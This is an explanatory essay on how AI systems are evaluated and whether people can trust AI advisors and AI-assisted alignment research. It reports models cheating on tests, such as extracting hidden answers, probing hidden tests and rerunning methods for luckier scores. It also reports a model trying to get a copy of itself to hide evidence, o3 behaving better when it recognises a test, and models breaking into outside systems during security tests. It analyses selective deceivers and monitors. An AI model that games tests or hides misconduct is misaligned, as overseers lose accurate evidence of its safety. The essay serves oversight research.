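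The researchers also checked whether the repairs had damaged the models' other abilities. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every method still passed, because the samples were so small that only a drop of about 11 to 13 points would reliably have caused a method to fail. They say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that nothing changed.

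Claude Opus 4.8 also monitored the agents. One monitor read their code before it ran, and another searched the records afterwards for cheating. The search found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had rerun the same method to get a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of a test into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported involved a confirmed attempt to cheat. The 2.4% excludes any cheating that the monitor did not recognise, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

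A smaller experiment was more circular, because Claude Sonnet 5's work was judged on Petri, the same measure it was trying to improve. Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its Petri score to 65%. The released version, after all of Anthropic's own safety training, scored 72%. The result shows that Sonnet 5 can raise the Petri score, but not whether the model became safer in use to the same degree. The researchers call their tests proxies.

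Developers have also begun to use a model to work on its own tests. In the *system card* for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model to find faults in the software that evaluated it. The company noted the risk that a badly behaved model could influence the tests meant to catch it. This could happen even without intent, because a model that repairs a test may remove whatever made the model fail, and a hurried engineer may accept the change without fully understanding it.

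Later that year Anthropic assessed incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during badly configured security tests. It wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic learned this from what the models had done to computers outside the company, which no audit score could have shown. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.

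### Tests that a model can recognise or cheat on

A model can affect what its test results mean, even when the questions have known answers, which seems to avoid circularity. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

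In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In other tasks, it submitted work designed to reveal the hidden tests. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
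|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be false. Counting it as a success gives credit for a skill that the test was not meant to measure. Discarding such attempts loses data from several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a long horizon. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend in AI and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

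METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A model can also distort its record by behaving well when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that a user needs, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it was made aware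 of being tested and more if it was made unaware. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model getting better at recognising tests.

The researchers could examine the problem from outside because they could read the reasoning and intervene in it. This depends on models continuing to write down such thoughts, and the experiments with hints showed that models often leave out what influenced them. A user who sees only the 0.4% has less evidence. If a model that behaves badly in ordinary use would recognise 95% of tests and behave perfectly in those, it is nearly as likely as a trustworthy model to behave well in a test, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

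GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, and OpenAI's records included its attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect and report worse tendencies. METR says it could be more concerned about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Checking whether it had would require access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators who test a model shortly before its release do not normally have.

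## Whether AI systems can be used to check AI systems

Evaluators who suspect that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test could look for evidence in its developer's records. Since a developer's agents can produce tens of millions of transcripts a week, another AI system would have to read most of them, and someone who doubts AI systems in general will also doubt the one that does the reading. She could argue as follows:

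1. On matters that people cannot check, they can judge an AI advisor only by evidence that AI systems produce.
2. Such evidence counts only if people have prior reason to think that the system producing it is reliable.
3. The only such reasons also come from AI systems.
4. Therefore, nobody can be justified in trusting AI advisors on those matters.

Suppose AI systems have written a new control program for a country's power grid, and the program is too long for anyone to read. The grid's operator asks an AI advisor whether the program is safe to install, and the advisor says it is. To find out whether she should believe this, she has a second system assess the advisor and a third assess the second. Eventually she must either return to a system she has already used or stop at one she has no reason to trust.

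This is the problem of the criterion, confined to AI systems. Most philosophers assume that an argument contains a mistake if it implies that people know nothing. But if this argument is right, people still have everything they know from other sources, and the operator could keep her old program. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to show which premise is false.

People do not need AI-produced evidence to judge an answer they can check without trusting its author. In the programming language Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof, so a reader has to trust the checking program but not whoever wrote the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, came with a Lean certificate for each result. In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*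 (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had certificates, and OpenAI conceded that some of the others might be faulty. It withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Even with a certificate, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a Cambridge-led study that found that the certificate for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem did not correspond to the written proof, although the lead researcher thinks the certified proof is probably sound. Most questions about medicine, policy or the safety of AI systems have no such proofs, so the sceptical argument still applies to them.

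### Whether default trust extends to AI systems

The demand for a prior reason applies Barnett's requirement to AI systems. Anti-reductionists reject that requirement for human speakers, and might say that the operator may believe her advisor unless she has a reason not to. But their grounds for default trust do not easily extend to AI systems. Reid relied on people's natural tendency to tell the truth, whereas a language model's tendencies come from its training, and the operator needs evidence to know whether truthfulness is one of them. Burge took an intelligible statement as the sign of a rational source. Developers train models to write intelligibly about everything, so an advisor may be just as intelligible when it is wrong.

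Assurance views base trust on the speaker taking responsibility for what they say. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, reports wide agreement that scientists who depend on work they cannot check need to trust their colleagues, not just rely on them, and that people can trust only those they can hold accountable. A physicist on Hardwig's 99-author paper could blame a colleague who measured carelessly. If an AI system had made the measurements, he could blame whoever chose to use it, but that person might also be unable to find out how it reached its results. A developer could accept legal liability for its AI advisor's mistakes, but that would only be ordinary evidence that the developer has an incentive to be careful.

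Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, classify chatbots as tools for thinking, along with online calendars and navigation systems. They think a belief based on a chatbot's answer is similar to one based on a thermometer reading, except that a user can also question the chatbot and challenge its mistakes. They worry that its fluency encourages trust even though most users don't know what text it learned from or how it arrives at its answers. In March 2023 one of them asked ChatGPT when the *Mona Lisa* was painted, and it answered 1802, about three centuries too late. If an AI advisor is an instrument, it needs the same independent support as Roxanne's fuel gauge.

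Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, notes that users argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get frustrated when they are evasive. Users thus treat chatbots as *informants*, whose word they weigh, rather than as mere sources of information, like thermometers, a distinction he traces to the philosopher Edward Craig. He thinks it is inconsistent to treat a chatbot as an informant about history but dismiss everything it says about its own inner states. He asks only that people assess those statements without prejudice, not that they believe them, and he grants that training taints them. If developers train a model to deny that it is conscious, its denials may show only that the training worked. The same is true if they train a model to describe itself as dependable.

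How people treat chatbots also doesn't show how much they should trust them. A user who objects to an answer may take "You're right, I was mistaken" as an admission. If the chatbot would have said this whether or not he was right, it is no evidence that he was.

Rico Hauswald writes of "artificial epistemic authorities", which suggests something closer to a patient's dependence on a cardiologist. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis from Virginia Tech, places him among philosophers who adapt existing concepts to suit AI. The usual concept of testimony requires an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. The thesis recommends keeping that concept and reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, the way scientists reason with models. A user could then ask Goldman's questions about an AI advisor's record and biases without supposing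 that it intends anything. But she could not assume that the advisor deserves the default trust given to people, because it might lack whatever justifies that trust.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. They oppose the view that people have a duty to rely on a sufficiently accurate system. Someone who agrees with them can still use the system's predictions as evidence alongside what she already knows, without letting them replace her own judgement.

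None of these views gives the operator a right to take her advisor's word without a prior reason. However, the sceptic's premise covers more than taking a system's word. The operator can also draw conclusions from the fact that a system gave a certain answer. Suppose she submits the control program twice, the second time with its parts renamed and reordered. If the assessor calls one version safe and the other unsafe, she learns without having to trust it that it has made a mistake. Matching verdicts would be weaker evidence, like the consistent answers of the witness to the van accident. An AI system's output can therefore count as evidence before anyone has reason to think the system reliable, as long as people have some idea of what an unreliable system would have done.

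### Reasons that start from what people know

Some reasons for trusting an AI system also come from outside AI systems. Suppose engineers write ten short programs, plant faults in five of them, and ask the assessor which are safe. The engineers know the right answers because they planted the faults. If the assessor gets all ten right, that result is about 610 times as likely from a system that is right 95% of the time as from one that guesses (0.95^10 / 0.5^10).

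The sceptic can grant that the assessor is skilled with short programs and reply that this does not guarantee success with a program that nobody can read. Reductionists about testimony face the same gap when they extend trust from everyday reports to reports of ancient battles. This reply changes her argument, though. She no longer claims that people have no evidence of their own, only that their evidence doesn't extend to programs nobody can read.

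People might try to check a new model's work with an older model that many people have used long enough to learn its usual mistakes. The older model's record is better established, but it may not be able to follow the new model's work. If it approves every sound program and half of the faulty ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the probability that a program is sound from 50% to 67%. Running it again adds no evidence if it misses the same faults each time.

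Using a rival developer's model as the checker would have advantages, because the rival has no reason to hide its competitor's faults and probably trained its model somewhat differently. But the two models will have learned from much of the same text, and models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

### Chains in which each model vets the next

Developers could also move in small steps from models that people can check alone to models that they cannot. People would check a weak model thoroughly, use it to help them check a slightly stronger one, and so on. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, analyses a plan of this kind for *alignment research*, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

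The plan begins with Agent 0, which people have established is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden objective). Agent 0 helps them gather evidence about whether Agent 1 is scheming. They then estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming, and deploy it if the estimate is high enough. Agent 1 helps them assess Agent 2 in the same way, and so on. The hope is that neighbouring agents will be similar enough for each to do the research needed to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues describe this as bootstrapping. It differs from Roxanne's version because it starts with a source that people have checked, and any of the assessments could be unfavourable.

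Even so, small risks add up. If each of ten links has a 95% chance of holding and the links are independent, the chance that all ten hold is

0.95^10 = 0.60

For 95% confidence in the whole chain, each link would need a 99.5% chance of holding. Someone who reads only the final assessment could easily miss this, because the 95% given there is the chance that the last link holds, assuming the earlier ones did.

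The links may not be independent. If they tend to fail together, the chance that all of them hold could be as high as 95%, and if no two ever fail together, it is 50%. Shared weaknesses therefore make it more likely that the whole chain holds, although they make a panel of judges less useful.

Besides ruling out scheming at each link, assessors may have to judge whether the next link can work. Bowkis and colleagues note that if an agent will do alignment research, its assessors must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next agent. If this second condition also has a 95% chance of holding at each link, independently of the first, the chance that all ten links hold falls to 0.95^20, or about 36%. People can rely less on the chain by testing a late agent directly. Engineers can plant faults for Agent 9 to find, as they could for Agent 0,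 but this again tests it only on problems that people understand.

### An advisor that lies only where nobody can check

All these methods depend on a system behaving much the same in unchecked cases as in checked ones. Suppose the grid operator's advisor has a 0.9 probability of being honest and a 0.1 probability of being a *selective deceiver*. An honest advisor is right about safety 95% of the time. A deceiver is just as accurate on questions that people can check, but answers "safe" to all others.

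The two kinds of advisor are equally likely to have a perfect record on checked answers, so the likelihood ratio of such a record is 1. The probability that the advisor is honest therefore stays at 0.9, however many answers the record covers.

The operator now asks about the control program, which nobody can check and which she thinks is as likely to be safe as unsafe. The probabilities of the answer "safe" are

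P("safe" | safe) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955

P("safe" | unsafe) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

so the probability that the program is safe, given that answer, is

0.955 / (0.955 + 0.145) = 0.87

Without the possibility of deceit, the figure would be 0.95. Even if honest advisors never made mistakes, it would rise only to 0.91.

The advisor's answer is evidence, since it raises her confidence that the program is safe from 50% to 87%. Whether that justifies installing it depends on the stakes. The odds that the program is safe are about 6.6 to 1, so on average she gains by installing it only if a faulty program would do less than 6.6 times as much harm as a safe one would do good. A faulty program that caused a national blackout could easily do more harm than that.

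She might seek a second opinion from copies of the same advisor. Copies share a type, so either all of them are honest or all of them are deceivers. Suppose that honest copies make their mistakes independently. If all five copies answer "safe", the probability that the program is safe is

(0.9 × 0.95^5 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.95^5 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05^5 + 0.1) = 0.89

The table compares copies with advisors whose types and mistakes are both independent.

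| Number of advisors, all answering "safe" | Confidence if they are copies | Confidence if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 87% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 89% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 81% | Over 99.99% |

A second copy helps slightly because it might catch an honest mistake. After that, each additional copy that agrees makes the operator less confident, because unanimity among many copies is evidence of deceit. Even if the program is safe, twenty honest copies would all say so only 36% of the time, whereas twenty deceivers always would.

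By the same reasoning, she should prefer a split vote to a unanimous one, as long as deceivers always give the same answer. If four copies answer "safe" and one answers "unsafe", they can't be deceivers. The "unsafe" answer cancels one of the "safe" answers, and the remaining three put the odds that the program is safe at 19^3, or 6,859 to 1. But a more sophisticated deceiver could have a copy dissent now and then.

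Independent advisors are much better, but their independence has to be nearly complete. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a common cause, such as a widely used training method, has made all five of them deceivers. The operator's confidence after all five say "safe" then falls from 99.99% to about 97.5%.

Another remedy is to check the advisor's answer to a question it doesn't expect anyone to check. The engineers could describe a program that looks unreadable but that they know is faulty. If the advisor answers "unsafe", it isn't a deceiver of this kind. If it answers "safe", the probability that it is honest falls from 90% to 31%. But if deceivers recognise most traps and answer them as honest advisors would, the operator learns little from the answer "unsafe", just as one learns little from good behaviour by a model that recognises tests.

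The operator's result depends heavily on the probability of deceit she started with. If it was 1%, she can be 94% confident in the advisor's "safe", but if it was 50%, she can be only 65% confident. She cannot determine which figure to use from checked answers, so she would have to rely on traps the advisor fails to recognise, or on evidence about how its developers trained it and how it works internally.

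An advisor could behave this way without any hidden plan. During training, people can correct only the mistakes they notice. A developer that rewarded reassuring answers might produce an advisor that is accurate where people can check it and reassuring everywhere else.

### The dispute over AI-assisted alignment research

Alignment researchers want AI systems to help judge whether more powerful ones are safe. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks this has a real chance of working, though it could plausibly fail. He argues that if AI systems start to improve AI very quickly, human researchers will be too few and too slow to keep it safe on their own. He aims for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks building this should be easier than making a superintelligence safe, and would help greatly with that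 larger task.

Needing a source does not improve the evidence that it is reliable, just as sealing Roxanne's tank would not improve her gauge's record. Carlsmith's case therefore rests on how people could evaluate the research. He distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. People can judge the work directly or with help from AI, but he finds it hard to see how this help could let ordinary online workers assess new research in string theory. To judge the process, people can study how a system behaves on tasks they can check, examine its internal workings, and predict how it will behave on tasks they cannot check.

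Carlsmith also divides research by how easy it is to evaluate. For some research, people only need to check whether a number has gone up. In what he calls normal science, which for him includes mathematics, they can run experiments and check proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly have to judge arguments by thinking about them, and they have a much poorer record of reaching agreement. Much alignment research is experimental, so he proposes automating that part first. Automated researchers could then do a huge amount of work on methods for evaluating the conceptual part, including ways to detect scheming.

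John Wentworth had given a reason to doubt such plans a few months earlier. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he predicts that the greatest danger will come from "slop", poor work that looks fine at first glance. In his scenario, researchers ask an early, roughly human-level AI how to make a superintelligence safe. It gives them a plausible answer, which they cannot test without building the superintelligence. They believe it and go ahead. Showing that the AI wasn't scheming would not have protected them, because an honest system can be wrong.

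Wentworth doubts that it would help to ask the AI to find faults in its own proposal or to prove that it will work, because finding an argument that convinces a few particular researchers is much easier than solving the problem. Suppose that a bad argument has a 5% chance of convincing them, and that the AI tries 100 arguments before choosing one to present. Even if the proposal is hopeless, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one argument would convince them. Since the researchers would almost certainly see a convincing argument whether or not the proposal works, seeing one is almost no evidence that it does.

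*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) summarises a related worry, which it attributes to Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI to do alignment research because they don't know how to do it themselves. If they train AI on their own confused ideas, they will get those ideas back. They can grade answers instead of producing them, but the worry is that this advantage may be small. It is large for a proof in Lean and much smaller in philosophy, where people can argue for decades about which of two answers is better.

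The researcher Abram Demski finds Wentworth's scenario plausible, but in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) he suggests that people who want AI to be more capable and people who want it to be safe share an interest in preventing slop. Carlsmith similarly argues that developers will put great effort into learning how to evaluate AI's work, because they need to do so in every field. Until they succeed, he argues, the difficulty of evaluation will also slow the automation of research that makes AI more powerful. He acknowledges that the solutions may arrive too late, and that mistakes in other fields may matter less.

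A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* develops this last point. Developers can eventually measure progress in making AI powerful by revenue or by chip and electricity production, and if one attempt fails, they can try another. But alignment depends on fallible human judgement, and some failures may be permanent. The commenter concludes that alignment may be harder to automate, however much effort people put into it.

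Bowkis and colleagues develop Wentworth's worry in more detail. They too set scheming aside and ask how honest agents could still mislead people. Physicists once widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and a new theory made them give up the idea. Alignment researchers can't rely on such corrections, because they may not discover that an assessment was too optimistic until after they have deployed a dangerous system.

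Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' mistakes to be harder to spot than people's. Developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those reviewers overlook. Some will be ones no person would make. For example, an agent might name the file containing a secret test of scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Carlsmith could answer that people can plant mistakes to measure how often reviewers miss them, but this works only for mistakes that people can think of.

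The agents could mislead people even if they made no mistakes in any single study. Suppose that ten studies all suggest that a new model is safe, and that each had a 90% chance of this result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the studies are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 3^10, or about 59,000. Now suppose that all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which none of them tests, and that if the theory is wrong, each study has a 90% chance of a favourable result whether or not the model is safe. If there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, the combined likelihood ratio is only about 5.

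An agent could pick out a few important studies for people to examine, but people would have to trust its judgement about which ones were important. Researchers have also proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about a claim until they reach a single point that a person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of those points will still divide human experts. Existing versions of debate also break a claim into steps that follow logically from one another, whereas a safety assessment requires weighing many uncertain and overlapping pieces of evidence.

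They nevertheless propose experiments that could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could give non-experts problems that only experts can judge, and see whether AI assistance brings the non-experts' verdicts closer to the experts'. They could also ask agents to continue completed research projects whose results are too recent for the agents to have learned. In both cases people know the answer independently of the systems under test. Good results would support Carlsmith's hope that people can use the work they can check to learn how far to trust the work they can't. A critic could still doubt whether a method that helps novices reach an expert's level would also help experts with problems nobody has solved.

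### AI advisors in public decisions

Some people hope that AI advisors will help societies reason better. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* describes hypothetical advisors that would simulate the effects of policies for governments and companies. If AI systems were about to start improving AI faster than anyone could control, honest and well-informed advisors would notice the danger and warn people, who could then coordinate a response.

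The essay also describes how this could fail. Companies have an incentive to train their models not to express concern about AI development. A model trained this way would be the operator's selective deceiver on the subject where the warning matters most, and its excellent record on tax law or crop yields would not reveal this. Advisors might also tell people what they want to hear. The essay recommends that they act more like doctors, who serve a patient's health and not just the patient's wishes. Finally, different groups might listen to different models, with cautious groups stopping while others race ahead. People who choose whichever advisor agrees with them could end up in the runaway echo chambers Nguyen describes.

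The essay recommends testing advisors for good habits of reasoning and giving them a shared body of knowledge that people can inspect. A commenter asks whether this can work in fields with little data. AI systems do best where developers can give them plenty of feedback, as in games, mathematics and programming. They do less well in areas like philosophy and long-term strategy, including advice about whether to slow AI development. The commenter also worries that fixing this weakness might require making AI more capable in general, which could bring the danger closer.

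*Who Checks the Fact Checkers* is more sceptical about giving advisors this role. It warns that people who use AI to combat misinformation, or who use expert consensus to guide AI, risk becoming overconfident in authorities that can be wrong. It argues for a decentralised approach inspired by John Stuart Mill, in which AI supports public argument between people instead of settling it for them. When nobody can check the answers, public argument may also fail to identify the right one. But it makes people more likely to hear a dissenting advisor, and in the operator's case dissent was more useful than the agreement of twenty copies.
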